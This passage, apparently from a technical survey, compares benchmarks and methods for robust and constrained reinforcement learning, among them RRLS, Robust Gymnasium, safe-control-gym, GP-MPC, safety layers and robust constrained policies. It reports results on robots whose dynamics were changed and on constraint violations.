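This suite lets a tester lengthen the pole and count how often the cart leaves its permitted stretch of track. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did not report such a test. They counted violations without the disturbances and left the constraints out of the combined experiment. Later researchers used the suite to test constrained policies under changed dynamics.

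### Mean, worst case and drop from nominal

A sweep produces a whole curve, which benchmarks usually reduce to one or two numbers. If a tester tries $m$ versions of the dynamics, $P_1,\dots,P_m$, the common scores are

$$\text{mean}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}J(\pi,P_i),\qquad \text{worst case}=\min_{i}J(\pi,P_i),\qquad \text{drop}=J(\pi,\bar P)-J(\pi,P_i).$$

The drop is how much the return falls when the dynamics change from the nominal dynamics $\bar P$. Testers may report it for each change, for the worst one, or as a percentage.

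Suppose a tester tries two policies on five pole lengths, starting with the nominal length. Policy A gets returns of 900, 900, 900, 900 and 100, while policy B gets 700 every time.

| Score | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 740 | 700 |
| Worst-case return | 100 | 700 |
| Largest drop from nominal | 800 | 0 |

Policy A has the better mean score but does much worse on the other two scores. It is the better choice if the fifth pole is rare and dropping it is harmless. Policy B is better if the designer cannot rule out that pole and a fall would break the robot.

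The drop in return can mislead when testers report it alone, because a policy that earns a return of only 300 at every length also shows no drop. The worst case is harder to measure than the mean. Testing ten values for each of three parameters requires 1,000 versions of the robot, and the true minimum may lie between two of them. Noise tends to make the measured worst case too low, because the lowest of many noisy averages usually falls below the true minimum of the tested versions.

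### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) presents the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, which has six tasks: a four-legged ant, HalfCheetah, a hopper, a walker, a humanoid that has to stand up, and a cart with a pole. For each task, the suite provides ranges for one, two or three physical parameters, mostly masses and friction, and a set of forces that an adversary can apply to the body. The tester divides the parameter ranges into a regular grid and runs the fixed policy at every point to measure its mean and worst-case performance. None of the six tasks has a constraint cost.

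Zouitine and colleagues compared five algorithms on five of the tasks with three parameters varying, using ten training runs per algorithm. They trained TD3, a standard algorithm, on the nominal robot. M2TD3 trains against an adversary that picks the physical parameters. RARL is the adversarial training method of Pinto and colleagues, and in NR-MDP an adversary disturbs the policy's inputs. The paper scales scores so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1 on each task.

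| Method | Worst-case score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 ranks first on the worst case and domain randomization ranks first on the mean, as their training objectives would suggest. RARL beats the standard algorithm on the worst case but scores below it on the mean. NR-MDP scores below the standard algorithm on both, possibly because training against disturbed inputs did not make it robust to changes in mass and friction.

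Zouitine and colleagues warn that results on many of the tasks varied too much between training runs to support firm conclusions. On the humanoid, for example, M2TD3's worst-case score was 1 ± 3.32. The reversal between worst-case and mean rankings is clearest on the ant, where the spreads were small. Domain randomization scored far lower than M2TD3 there in the worst case (0.06 against 1) but higher on the mean (1.65).

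Some methods in the comparison also have more information than others. Domain randomization and M2TD3 can train on dynamics from the same ranges that the grid covers, whereas TD3 trains only on the nominal robot. The scores therefore measure how well a method handles a known range and do not predict its performance outside that range.

### Robust Gymnasium

Robust Gymnasium, by Gu and colleagues, aims for breadth, with more than sixty tasks in eleven sets, including robot arms, dexterous hands, a humanoid and teams of robots. A tester chooses where the disturbance acts (on measurements and rewards, on inputs, or on the environment) and how often. The disturbance may be random noise, chosen by an adversary, a change in the robot's own body, or an outside event such as wind. In one task, a second arm gets in the way of the first.

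The adversary can be a large language model. It receives a task description, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state for the policy to act on. In the ant task, this attack reduced PPO's return more than uniform random noise did.

OMPO, which is designed to handle changing dynamics, also lost much of its return when gravity and wind varied for the ant and when the hopper's torso and foot changed length. In a door-opening task, the door's starting distance and handle height changed together. RSC, a method designed for such linked changes, kept a steady return and was more robust than two other methods.

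Nine of the tasks have constraints, such as speed limits and a requirement not to fall. Gu and colleagues tested two constrained algorithms, CRPO and PCRPO, on a walker, adding noise either to its inputs or to the constraint cost that the learner observed. CRPO's performance deteriorated quickly, while PCRPO performed better with the noise than without it. Noise on the observed cost is an unusual disturbance because it gives the learner false information about violations without changing the robot. Both tests applied the noise during training, and neither changed the robot's mass or friction, so the results do not show whether a trained policy would satisfy its constraints on a different robot.

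### Robust methods under larger changes

A later revision of the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes both suites as young, with fewer users than general robustness libraries in machine learning. RobustRLlib, released in October 2026, includes more methods than either suite, with 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones. Chen and colleagues tested them under 273 perturbation settings.

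Their largest experiment covered 20 algorithms and 220 settings grouped into four levels of severity, with five training runs per algorithm and 20 test episodes per setting. For the walking and running robots, gravity differed from its nominal value by 10 per cent at the mildest level and by 40 per cent at the most severe. They scaled each task's scores so that 0 and 100 corresponded to fixed reference returns, which in several tasks were those of a random policy and an expert policy. Scores for both robust and standard methods fell as the changes grew, and the robust methods' average lead was 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the most severe.

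Many of these perturbations were held out of training. On the walking and running robots, for example, domain randomization varied gravity, body dimensions and motor strength only within 10 per cent of their nominal values, so the three more severe levels were outside the training range.

Methods did not reliably do best under the kind of disturbance they were designed for. An algorithm trained against false measurements scored highest among the online methods under both disturbed measurements and disturbed inputs. When Chen and colleagues combined changes to the dynamics, signals and timing, the strongest algorithms they tested fell below half their nominal scores.

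*MSK-Bench* (2026) extends such tests to more complex bodies. It adds noise to the inputs and measurements of simulated human bodies driven by muscles and randomizes their dynamics.

### The tester's range

All of these scores depend on which changes the tester includes. If the tester adds a sixth pole length on which policy A again has a return of 100 and policy B a return of 700, policy A's mean falls from 740 to 633. Policy B then scores better on the mean as well, although neither policy has changed. If the tester instead leaves out both difficult poles, policy A has a mean of 900 and no drop.

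Published parameter ranges can be lopsided. In the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, the hopper's torso has a reference mass of 3.53, but the two- and three-parameter tests use masses between 0.1 and 3.0, so every torso tested is lighter than the reference. HalfCheetah's torso mass ranges from 98 per cent below its reference value to only 10 per cent above it. Good scores on these tests would be little evidence that either robot could handle a heavy load. Both ranges come from a 2022 paper by Tanabe and colleagues and, like the constraint-cost limit of 25, have become a convention. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) also uses them.

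Similarly, in the Real-World RL suite, even the mildest of the humanoid's four training ranges for joint damping (0.6 to 0.8) excludes the default robot, which has a listed damping of 0.1.

Measurements from a physical robot are a better basis for choosing a range. For a two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse, Chen and colleagues took the delay and noise on commands from hardware logs, then simulated levels both below and above those values. The policy had learned from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. It kept only a third of its nominal performance under the strongest blur, which changed its camera images by 13 per cent, but a brightness change that altered the images seven times as much had almost no effect. The size of a perturbation is therefore a poor guide to its harm, and a wide range may still miss the changes that affect performance.

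*LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark for robots whose surroundings change during a task, notes that robustness benchmarks normally set the conditions before the policy's first action. Such a test would not include a floor that becomes slippery halfway through. RobustRLlib does include some changes during an episode, such as a motor that gradually loses a fifth of its strength.

### Limits that the reward leaves out

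If a score ignores the constraint, testing over a wider range would not reveal violations. The cart-pole policy that balances poles of many lengths but rolls off the track would score as well across a sweep of pole lengths as it does at the nominal length, as long as leaving the track did not end the episode.

Chen and colleagues found a similar result with a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer. They tested it under fourteen changes, including different friction, cabinet mass and input delays, all beyond the ranges used in training. An episode met the constraint if its total cost for violating joint limits stayed below 20. A policy trained with domain randomization opened the drawer in 99.6 per cent of episodes but never met the constraint. SPiDR-PPO, which combines domain randomization with a constraint and an extra penalty where the simulated dynamics differ from each other, opened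 the drawer just as often but met the constraint in 84 per cent of episodes, a difference that the success rate alone would not show.

The changed dynamics may not have caused the first policy's violations. That policy was trained without a constraint, so it may have exceeded the joint limits on the nominal arm too. To find out whether the change in dynamics was responsible, a tester would also need the constraint cost under the nominal dynamics.

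*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies constrained policies for diabetes treatment, finds that work on domain randomization and adversarial training has mainly looked at reward and has left largely unexplored whether constraints still hold under changed conditions. Some newer robot benchmarks record both. *RoboPRO* (2026) changes the camera view, lighting, objects and instructions for simulated robot arms, and adds two separate measures of hazardous contact with the surroundings.

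## safe-control-gym, a benchmark that scores both

A tester can use safe-control-gym to set limits on a robot, change its mass or push it, and record return and violations in the same run. Yuan and colleagues released the suite in 2021 and published the final paper in 2022. They measured constraint satisfaction in one set of experiments and robustness in another. Two groups that used the suite in 2026 tested both together by counting violations on robots whose dynamics they had changed.

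### The robots and their tasks

The suite started with a cart-pole and two simplified quadrotors, one that moves only up and down and one that moves in a vertical plane. A quadrotor that flies in three dimensions came later. The planar quadrotor follows the equations

$$\ddot y=\frac{(T_1+T_2)\sin\theta}{m},\qquad \ddot z=\frac{(T_1+T_2)\cos\theta}{m}-g,\qquad \ddot\theta=\frac{(T_2-T_1)\,d}{I},$$

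where $y$ is the sideways position, $z$ the height and $\theta$ the tilt. $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the thrusts of the two pairs of rotors, $d$ is their lever arm, $m$ the mass and $I$ the moment of inertia. To move sideways, this drone first has to tilt, which leaves less thrust to hold it up. The cart-pole has a similar complication. To move right without dropping the pole, the cart must start by moving left, and near the left end of the track that first movement may break a limit.

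Each robot has two tasks. In stabilisation it must reach a fixed state and stay there, and in trajectory tracking it must follow a moving target along a circle, a sine wave, a figure of eight or a square. The reward at each step is

$$r_k=-\tfrac12\,(x_k-x_k^{\rm ref})^{\top}Q\,(x_k-x_k^{\rm ref})-\tfrac12\,(u_k-u_k^{\rm ref})^{\top}R\,(u_k-u_k^{\rm ref}),$$

where $x_k^{\rm ref}$ and $u_k^{\rm ref}$ are the target state and input, and the matrices $Q$ and $R$ set how much each kind of error counts. Control engineers have long used the negative of this sum as their objective, so the suite can score their controllers and learned policies on the same scale. It also offers the cart-pole's traditional reward of 1 for every step with the pole upright. The choice affects the comparison. PPO and SAC balanced the cart-pole along very different paths from the engineered controllers, and Yuan and colleagues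 think the different objectives were the likely cause.

### Equations for the controller

PPO can learn from states and rewards alone, but most control methods also need the equations of motion. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard feedback controller, uses the derivatives of the dynamics to approximate them by a linear model. Model predictive control has to predict the result of each input sequence it considers. A filter based on a control barrier function $h$ needs the rate

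$$\dot h=\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\,f(x,u),$$

which it cannot calculate without $f$. The Dynamic Systems Lab gives the lack of analytical models and constraint specifications as reasons why control researchers had made little use of the usual interface, OpenAI's Gym.

safe-control-gym therefore supplies the dynamics, the objective and the constraints as formulas in CasADi, a program that can differentiate them exactly. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) judges the suite to be the most suitable benchmark for its field, partly because barrier methods need these derivatives. The Real-World RL suite also has constraints and disturbances but no such formulas.

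The formulas describe what the designer believes about the robot, while a separate physics engine, Bullet, determines how the robot moves. The nominal dynamics are the equations given to a controller with a model, or the simulator settings during training for PPO. A tester can therefore create a mismatch by giving the controller a wrong model of an unchanged robot or by changing the robot after training.

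Constraints have the form $c^j(x_k,u_k)\le 0$ at every step, as in the 2021 review. They can be bounds, linear functions or quadratic functions of states, inputs or both, and the environment evaluates them after each step. The suite can introduce disturbances by randomizing the starting state, the masses, the pole's length and the drone's moment of inertia. It can also add white noise, a step or an impulse to the inputs or measurements, and apply external forces, which may imitate wind or come from a trained adversary. A configuration file stores these settings so that other laboratories can repeat the same disturbances.

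### GP-MPC and a model that is 50 per cent too heavy

GP-MPC combines model predictive control with a Gaussian process that learns the model's errors. Its advantage is easiest to see on the drone that moves only vertically. Suppose the drone weighs 1 kg and can produce 20 N of thrust, but its controller's model uses a mass of 1.5 kg. At full thrust, the model predicts an upward acceleration of 3.5 m/s², but the drone accelerates at 10.2 m/s². Starting from rest, it climbs 1.3 m in half a second instead of the predicted 0.44 m. A planner that relies on this model will let the drone pass a height limit while still predicting that the drone is well below it.

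GP-MPC keeps the wrong model and fits the Gaussian process to the recorded differences between predicted and actual next states. For each new prediction, the process returns an average correction and a standard deviation. The planner adds the correction to the model's prediction and then tightens the limit. For a height limit $z_{\max}$, the condition is

$$\mu_z+\beta\,\sigma_z\le z_{\max},$$

with $\mu_z$ the corrected prediction, $\sigma_z$ its standard deviation and $\beta$ about 2 for a 95 per cent interval. If $\sigma_z$ is 5 cm, the planned height must stay about 10 cm below the limit. In tube-based control, an engineer calculates the margin from an assumed bound on the disturbance. Here the margin comes from data, and it shrinks as the predictions become more certain.

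Brunke and colleagues tested GP-MPC on the planar quadrotor, which had to reach a fixed position without crossing a diagonal boundary. The prior model's mass and moment of inertia were 150 per cent of the true values. An ordinary linear predictive controller using this model calculated that full thrust would produce a shallow path, and the drone quickly crossed the boundary. GP-MPC learned from 800 recorded steps, or 80 seconds of flight, and kept the drone inside the boundary by a margin proportional to the 95 per cent interval.

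Yuan and colleagues found similar results. With parameters overestimated by 50 per cent, GP-MPC balanced the cart-pole almost the same way as an LQR controller with the correct parameters. They also tested the planar quadrotor on a path that went outside the limits. GP-MPC stayed within the limits and followed the path as closely as they allowed. PPO with a safety layer did not follow the path or stay fully within the limits.

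Before any learning, GP-MPC performed as well as PPO and SAC did after 400 seconds of simulated data on one task and 1,000 seconds on the other. It reached its best performance with roughly a tenth of the data. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the prior model, which was useful despite being inaccurate.

These experiments measure constraint satisfaction with a wrong model. But GP-MPC corrected its model using data from the same robot it then controlled, so the corrected model was no longer very wrong. If someone attached a payload after the data was collected, the learned corrections would describe the drone without it, and the 95 per cent interval might no longer contain the true error. Neither paper reports such a test.

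### The safety layer

Dalal and colleagues designed the safety layer in 2018 for learners that have no equations. Before the policy trains, neural networks learn how the inputs affect each constraint one step later:

$$c^j(x_{k+1})\approx c^j(x_k)+g^j(x_k)^{\top}u_k .$$

The network's output $g^j$ estimates how much each unit of input raises the constraint function. During training and use, the layer applies the input closest to the policy's proposal $u_\pi$ that keeps the right-hand side at or below zero. When only one limit matters, the answer has a closed form,

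$$u=u_\pi-\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{c(x)+g^{\top}u_\pi}{g^{\top}g}\right)g .$$

Suppose a cart has a mass of 1 kg, ignoring its pole, and is moving 0.1 m/s below its speed limit. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds, so a push of 1 N adds 0.02 m/s per step. If the policy proposes 8 N, that push would take the cart 0.06 m/s over the limit, so the layer reduces it to 5 N.

On a cart that weighs 0.8 kg, each newton adds 0.025 m/s, so the same 5 N push takes the cart 0.025 m/s over the limit. A designer could have allowed for the lighter cart by treating the limit as 0.02 m/s lower, which would have reduced the push to 4 N. The layer has a setting for such a margin, but the method does not relate the margin to a range of masses.

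A limit on position is harder to enforce with a layer that looks one step ahead, because in that step a push changes the cart's speed but moves the cart only a millimetre or two. Brunke and colleagues still tested the layer on a cart-pole with position limits, comparing it with plain PPO and with PPO that had a reward penalty near the limits. They trained each method on more than nine hours of simulated data and used ten random seeds.

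The two versions that accounted for the limit performed equally well after training and violated it much less often than plain PPO. The safety layer led to fewer violations than the penalty and did not slow learning, but the slack variable that determines how strongly it responds near a limit needed careful tuning. Each episode ended as soon as the cart crossed a limit, so the violation count did not measure how long a policy would have stayed outside.

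### Violations against training data

Yuan and colleagues then compared four methods on cart-pole stabilisation: plain PPO, PPO with a safety layer, GP-MPC and a learned barrier-function filter. They plotted the share of time each method spent violating constraints against the amount of training data. The barrier-function filter calculates $\dot h$ from the suite's equations and uses a neural network to learn the error that a wrong model causes in this rate.

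GP-MPC and the barrier filter reduced constraint violations with much less data than PPO with a safety layer. After training, all three spent similar shares of time violating constraints. Plain PPO also improved with training but did not match GP-MPC or the barrier filter. Because those two methods started with equations, the experiment shows how much prior knowledge can reduce the data a learner needs, but it does not show that one learning rule is safer than another once both have enough data.

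Brunke and colleagues had earlier added a safety filter to a trained PPO policy that violated the cart-pole's limits. The filter, called model predictive safety certification, looks for a sequence of inputs that leads back to a safe set. It changed the policy's inputs early in the run and mostly near the limits, and the cart-pole stayed within them. They call this a proof of concept. The filter used the suite's equations to make predictions, and the experiment did not vary the robot.

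### Sweeps of pole length and input noise

To test robustness, Yuan and colleagues varied the length of the cart-pole's pole and, separately, the size of random noise on its input. They compared plain PPO, PPO trained with random pole lengths, and RAP. RAP, a method from Vinitsky and colleagues, trains a policy against a population of adversaries, which here disturbed the inputs.

RAP withstood input noise but not changes in pole length. Domain randomization transferred better. The policy trained on random pole lengths had a higher return than plain PPO in both sweeps, although it had not been trained with input noise. Robustness to one kind of change therefore carried over to another only in some cases, much as Chen and colleagues later found with far more methods. Yuan and colleagues did not tune the methods or claim that any was superior, so the ranking is weak evidence.

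Yuan and colleagues report only task performance for the sweeps, with no violation counts for the longer or shorter poles or the noisy inputs. They tested the safety layer, the barrier filter and GP-MPC only for constraint satisfaction, and domain randomization and RAP only for robustness. Plain PPO, which was designed for neither, was the only method they tested for both.

Brunke and colleagues had left the evaluation of robustness to future work. Yuan continued their work in a master's thesis at the University of Toronto, *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* (2022), which evaluates model-free learning methods on three safety metrics: constraint satisfaction, robustness and transfer. In robot learning, transfer usually means performance after a move from the training simulator to another simulator or a physical robot. Transfer overlaps with robustness because such a move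 also changes the dynamics, but in a parameter sweep the tester knows exactly which parameter changed and by how much. The research group also used the suite for a drone competition in 2022.

### Return and violations under the same disturbances

*Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports both return and violations under disturbances. The tasks were stabilisation and tracking for the cart-pole and the quadrotor, with noise in the measurements, impulses to the inputs, or random changes to parameters such as pole length and drone mass. The paper tested three constrained learning algorithms with and without its own method, also called Fuz-RL, as well as RAMU, an existing method that combines constraints with robustness to model errors. The table shows the results for quadrotor tracking under changed dynamics, averaged over ten seeds.

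| Method | Return | Share of violations |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 203 | 0.58 |
| The same with Fuz-RL | 194 | 0.38 |
| CUP | 152 | 0.12 |
| The same with Fuz-RL | 168 | 0.12 |
| CPPO | 124 | 0.73 |
| The same with Fuz-RL | 151 | 0.59 |
| RAMU | 123 | 0.31 |

PPO with a multiplier would rank first if the benchmark measured only return, but it has almost five times as many violations as CUP, which updates its policy more cautiously. Fuz-RL's effect on the two scores depends on the algorithm. It lowers the violations of PPO with a multiplier and slightly reduces its return, whereas it raises CUP's return and leaves its violations unchanged. A policy can also become more robust in its return without getting better at keeping its limits. On cart-pole tracking, Fuz-RL raised the return of PPO with a multiplier from 91 to 112, while the share of violations went from 0.21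 to 0.22.

The theory behind Fuz-RL aims at both robustness and constraint satisfaction. The method estimates the value of the next state at several noise levels, rather than searching for the worst dynamics. It combines the estimates with a fuzzy measure, a set of weights that need not be additive, so two disturbances together can count for more than the sum of their separate weights. Wan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on these weights, the problem is equivalent to a robust constrained decision process. However, the implementation they describe may not meet those conditions. Its network produces weights that sum to one, which under the paper's equation reduces the combination to an ordinary weighted average, apart from small numerical adjustments. The results may still be good, but an average over noise levels does not guarantee that the constraints hold in the worst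 case.

The main comparison also lacks scores for the undisturbed robots. PPO with a multiplier has a violation share of 0.58 under changed dynamics and 0.48 under noisy measurements, but it may have violated the limits often even without any disturbance.

### Default settings that break the limits

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, counted violations both with and without disturbances, after finding two problems in the suite's quadrotor tasks. The software silently replaced their configured starting states with its own defaults, so about a third of episodes with the planar drone, and two thirds with the three-dimensional one, began outside the angle limits. The default figure-of-eight path for the three-dimensional drone also exceeds the speed limit on 41 per cent of its steps, so a drone that follows it perfectly violates the constraint.

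No policy can avoid a violation that exists at the first step, and a policy that tracks the figure of eight more closely may score worse on the constraint. Studies that keep these defaults therefore overstate how often a policy fails. Kushwaha and Biron restored the intended starting states and reduced the path to 0.7 of its size. They then repeated every experiment from an earlier version of their paper and found that some of its claims no longer held.

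### A drone that is 5 per cent heavier

Kushwaha and Biron trained policies with SAC on six of the suite's tasks and tested each policy on 50 episodes with the nominal robot and 20 episodes under each of five changes. They compared plain SAC with three safer versions, which used a reward penalty for violations, a Lagrange multiplier, and a barrier filter with a learned Koopman model. The Koopman model converts the robot's state into a longer list of features whose dynamics are approximately linear. The table gives results for stabilising the three-dimensional drone, as the percentage of episodes in which it broke a limit that the filter was designed to enforce.

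| Method | Nominal | Inputs one step late | 5% heavier | 5% lighter | Downward force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 3 | 1 | 100 | 61 | 18 |
| SAC with a penalty | 0 | 0 | 65 | 0 | 1 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC with the filter | 0 | 0 | 100 | 26 | 0 |

The policies with a multiplier and those with a filter had perfect scores on the nominal drone but failed in every episode when its mass was 5 per cent higher. Neither their nominal scores nor their results with late inputs or a downward force indicated that this would happen. The order of difficulty was different on the cart-pole, where inputs that arrived one step late led to violations in at least 77 per cent of episodes for every version of SAC.

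The heavier drone is an unusually hard case because the suite lets thrust vary by only 10 per cent around the level needed to hover, and the extra mass uses up half of the upward range. When Kushwaha and Biron replaced the filter's learned model with the suite's own equations for the nominal drone, the heavier drone still dropped below its minimum height in every episode, even though the equations' predictions were 10 to 1,000 times more accurate. They conclude that the change in mass and the thrust limit caused the failures, not the learned model.

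The thrust limit was only part of the cause, though, since SAC with a penalty avoided a violation in 35 per cent of the heavy episodes. A wider safety margin helped much more. Kushwaha and Biron tested margins up to eight times the calibrated one, each on 300 new episodes, with the drone in each episode drawn at random from the nominal one and the five changed versions. A margin passed if at most 8 of its 300 episodes were unsafe, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the true share of unsafe episodes is at most 5 per cent.

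Nineteen of the 20 quadrotor policies passed. On the three-dimensional drone, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 19.3 to 1.0 per cent in the mixture, and from 100 per cent to between 0 and 16 per cent among the heavy episodes. The average return rose slightly, from 184 to 188, because fewer episodes failed. A policy that had been unsafe in every episode on the heavier drone thus needed only a margin chosen to account for that drone. No margin passed on the cart-pole.

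This certificate covers an average over the six conditions, not each condition separately. If all six are equally likely, a policy that violates the limits in 30 per cent of episodes with the heavier drone, and never in the other five conditions, has an overall violation rate of 5 per cent. A designer who expects the drone to carry a payload every day would need to run the test on the heavier drone alone.

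### Limits and inputs that the filter missed

The filter's perfect nominal score also covered only the limits its designers had encoded. The three-dimensional drone broke at least one other limit, such as its velocity limit, in 6.3 per cent of steps while stabilising and 12.6 per cent while tracking. When Kushwaha and Biron added a Lagrange multiplier for all the constraints, both figures fell to zero. The tracking return fell from 213 to 204, the same as with the multiplier alone.

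They also found that a filter's model can be wrong even when the robot has not changed. In an earlier version, they calibrated the margin to cover 95 per cent of the model's errors, using flights in which a trained policy acted with a little random noise. For some policies that learned afterwards, it covered only 3 per cent of the errors. The recorded inputs depended almost entirely on the drone's state, so the model could not separate the effect of the motors from that of the state. It even had the wrong sign for one motor's effect on vertical speed.

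Larger random inputs during data collection raised the typical coverage on the quadrotors to between 88 and 96 per cent. Recalibrating the margin on the new policy's flights without correcting the model also restored the coverage, but made the margins 5 to 13 times larger and left the motors too little thrust to satisfy them reliably. Any controller that learns its model from flight data, including GP-MPC, could have the same problem if the inputs in the data vary too little.

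## Experiments that change the dynamics under a constrained policy

Some quadrotor policies stayed within their limits in every nominal test but exceeded them in every test with a drone 5 per cent heavier. Robust training might prevent such failures, but a designer can make the return robust, the constraint cost robust, or both, and making one robust may not make the other robust. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) used something close to a two-by-two design, training policies of all three kinds along with ordinary constrained policies and testing them all on the same altered robots.

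### Two robust objectives

Every policy in the experiment had a constraint and a Lagrange multiplier. The policies differed in whether the learner estimated the return, the constraint cost or both under the worst dynamics in an uncertainty set. Mankowitz and colleagues proposed two objectives, both with a robust constraint. One is the robust constrained decision process, which also uses the worst-case return. The other keeps the return nominal:

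$$\max_\pi J(\pi,\bar P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_C(\pi,P)\le d .$$

They suggest this version for robots whose constraint cost is much more sensitive to changed dynamics than their return.

During training the robot moves only under the nominal dynamics. After each step, the simulator also calculates where the same input would have taken the robot under the other dynamics in the set, and the learner estimates the future return and constraint cost from each of these next states. Suppose the set contains three pole masses, with estimated return and cost of 80 and 1 for the nominal pole, 70 and 4 for a heavier one, and 60 and 2 for the heaviest. A learner that makes both return and cost robust uses the worst value of each, a return of 60 and a cost of 4, even though they come from different poles. A learner that makes only the constraint robust uses 80 and 4. The learner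 repeats this choice at every step, so it trains as if the pole's mass could change during a run.

The six tasks came from the Real-World RL suite. In three of them, a cart-pole had to swing its pole up without letting the pole turn too fast near the top. In the others, either a two-legged walker had to keep its joint speeds within limits or a four-legged robot had to keep its joint angles within limits. The table lists the parameter that changed in each task.

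| Robot and parameter | Nominal value | Training values | Held-out values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, hinge damping | 0 | 0, 0.005, 0.01 | 0.0025 to 0.035 |
| Cart-pole, track damping | 0.001 | 0.001, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0 to 2.6 |
| Cart-pole, pole mass | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.8 |
| Four-legged robot, shin length | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.625, 0.70 | 0.85 to 1.2 |
| Walker, thigh length | 0.225 | 0.225, 0.20, 0.17 | 0.148 to 0.21 |
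| Walker, torso length | 0.3 | 0.3, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.42 to 0.57 |

Each training set has three values, one of them nominal. Testing uses ten held-out values for shin length and nine for every other parameter. Of these 55 values, 39 lie outside the range of the training values, including every shin and torso length, so the experiment mostly measures how policies perform under larger changes than they trained for. Each result is the average of five training runs with different random seeds, and the highest possible return is 1,000.

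### A fixed policy on changed robots

Mankowitz and colleagues first tested whether changing the dynamics would harm an ordinary constrained policy. They trained policies on ten tasks with a constrained version of D4PG, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had also tested. In each task, the policy learned to do the job and to meet the constraint on average. They then froze the policy and varied one parameter of the dynamics.

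They measured violations by the overshoot, $\psi=\max(0,\hat J_C-d)$, with the constraint cost averaged over an episode. As the parameter moved away from its nominal value, the return fell and the overshoot rose on all three kinds of robot. Meeting the constraint in training therefore did not prevent violations on a changed robot. But because both scores worsened together, this test could not show whether one remedy would fix both.

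### Return and overshoot on the held-out robots

The main experiment compared the four kinds of policy on the held-out robots, using D4PG and a second learning algorithm, DMPO. The table gives averages over all six tasks.

| Made robust | D4PG return | D4PG overshoot | DMPO return | DMPO overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
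| Constraint only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

In these tasks, making only the return robust barely changed the overshoot, which fell from 0.18 to 0.17 for D4PG and stayed at 0.19 for DMPO. Making the constraint robust reduced the overshoot by 0.07 to 0.09, whether or not the return was also robust.

It is less clear whether making only the constraint robust improves the return. With DMPO, it raised the return by 75 points, nearly as much as the 87 points from making only the return robust, but with D4PG it added just 11 points. Perhaps a walker that keeps its joints slower also stumbles less when its legs change length, but the experiment did not test this.

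The experiment is better evidence about constraint violations than about return. Mankowitz and colleagues report a spread of 57 to 93 points in the returns, and the D4PG versions differ in return by at most 61 points. The spread in overshoot is 0.036 to 0.053, smaller than the reductions that came with a robust constraint.

Even the best policies exceeded their limits on the held-out robots, with an average overshoot of 0.10. The threshold was 0.1 or 0.115 in five of the six tasks, so an overshoot of that size is about equal to the whole permitted cost there. If each violating step has a cost of 1, this is ten extra violating steps in every hundred.

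A fifth version, run only with D4PG, kept the worst-case constraint but averaged the return over the training dynamics instead of taking the minimum. Its return of 723 and overshoot of 0.12 were close to those of the version that was robust in both return and constraint, but it tended to do worse than that version when the dynamics changed a lot.

### One penalised score

Mankowitz and colleagues also combined the two measures into a penalised return,

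$$R_{\text{penalised}}=R-1000\,\psi .$$

For D4PG, this score is 491 for the policy that is robust in neither return nor constraint, 542 for return only, 579 for constraint only and 635 for both. The order is reasonable, but the score doesn't show where the gains came from. Making the return robust added 51 points, about two thirds of them from higher return. Making the constraint robust added 87 points, 76 of them from fewer violations. A policy with a return of 542 and no overshoot would also score 542, but a designer would treat it very differently from one with a return of 708 and an overshoot of 0.17.

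The weight of 1,000 makes an overshoot of 0.1 as bad as losing a tenth of the maximum return, and nothing in the task determines this weight. With a weight below about 390, the policy robust only in return would rank above the one robust only in constraint cost. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) used the same formula with a weight of 500, the largest value that the Lagrange multiplier could reach in training. The policy robust in both respects ranks first whatever the weight, because it has the highest return and the lowest overshoot.

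### Over-cautious policies

Overshoot does not measure how far a policy's constraint cost is below the threshold. On the walker with changed thigh lengths, both DMPO versions with a robust constraint met the limit on the nominal robot and on a held-out one, while the two versions without it did poorly on the held-out robot. Mankowitz and colleagues also plotted the constraint cost itself, which was well below the threshold for the robust versions. They take this as a sign that such policies may be overly conservative.

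The caution in this task seems to have come from the multipliers. For policies without a robust constraint, the multiplier fell quickly to zero once the nominal walker met its limit. For those with one, the learner adjusted the multiplier according to the worst estimate over three thigh lengths, so it stayed positive and kept penalising a walker that was already within its limit.

A robust constraint can do worse than an ordinary one if it makes the robot too cautious to learn the task. Bossens trained several methods to cross a five-by-five grid in which six cells incurred a constraint cost, and then changed the probability that a move would succeed. The method with a robust constraint met the cost limit but never reached the goal. Its penalised return was −200, against −134 for a constrained policy with no robust training. An adversarial method did best, at −77. It started from the nominal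 dynamics and gradually made them harder, choosing changes that worsened the combination of return and constraint cost. The robust constraint gave the best scores in a second grid, where avoiding the cells that incurred a cost was harder than finding the goal.

### Robust return without a constraint

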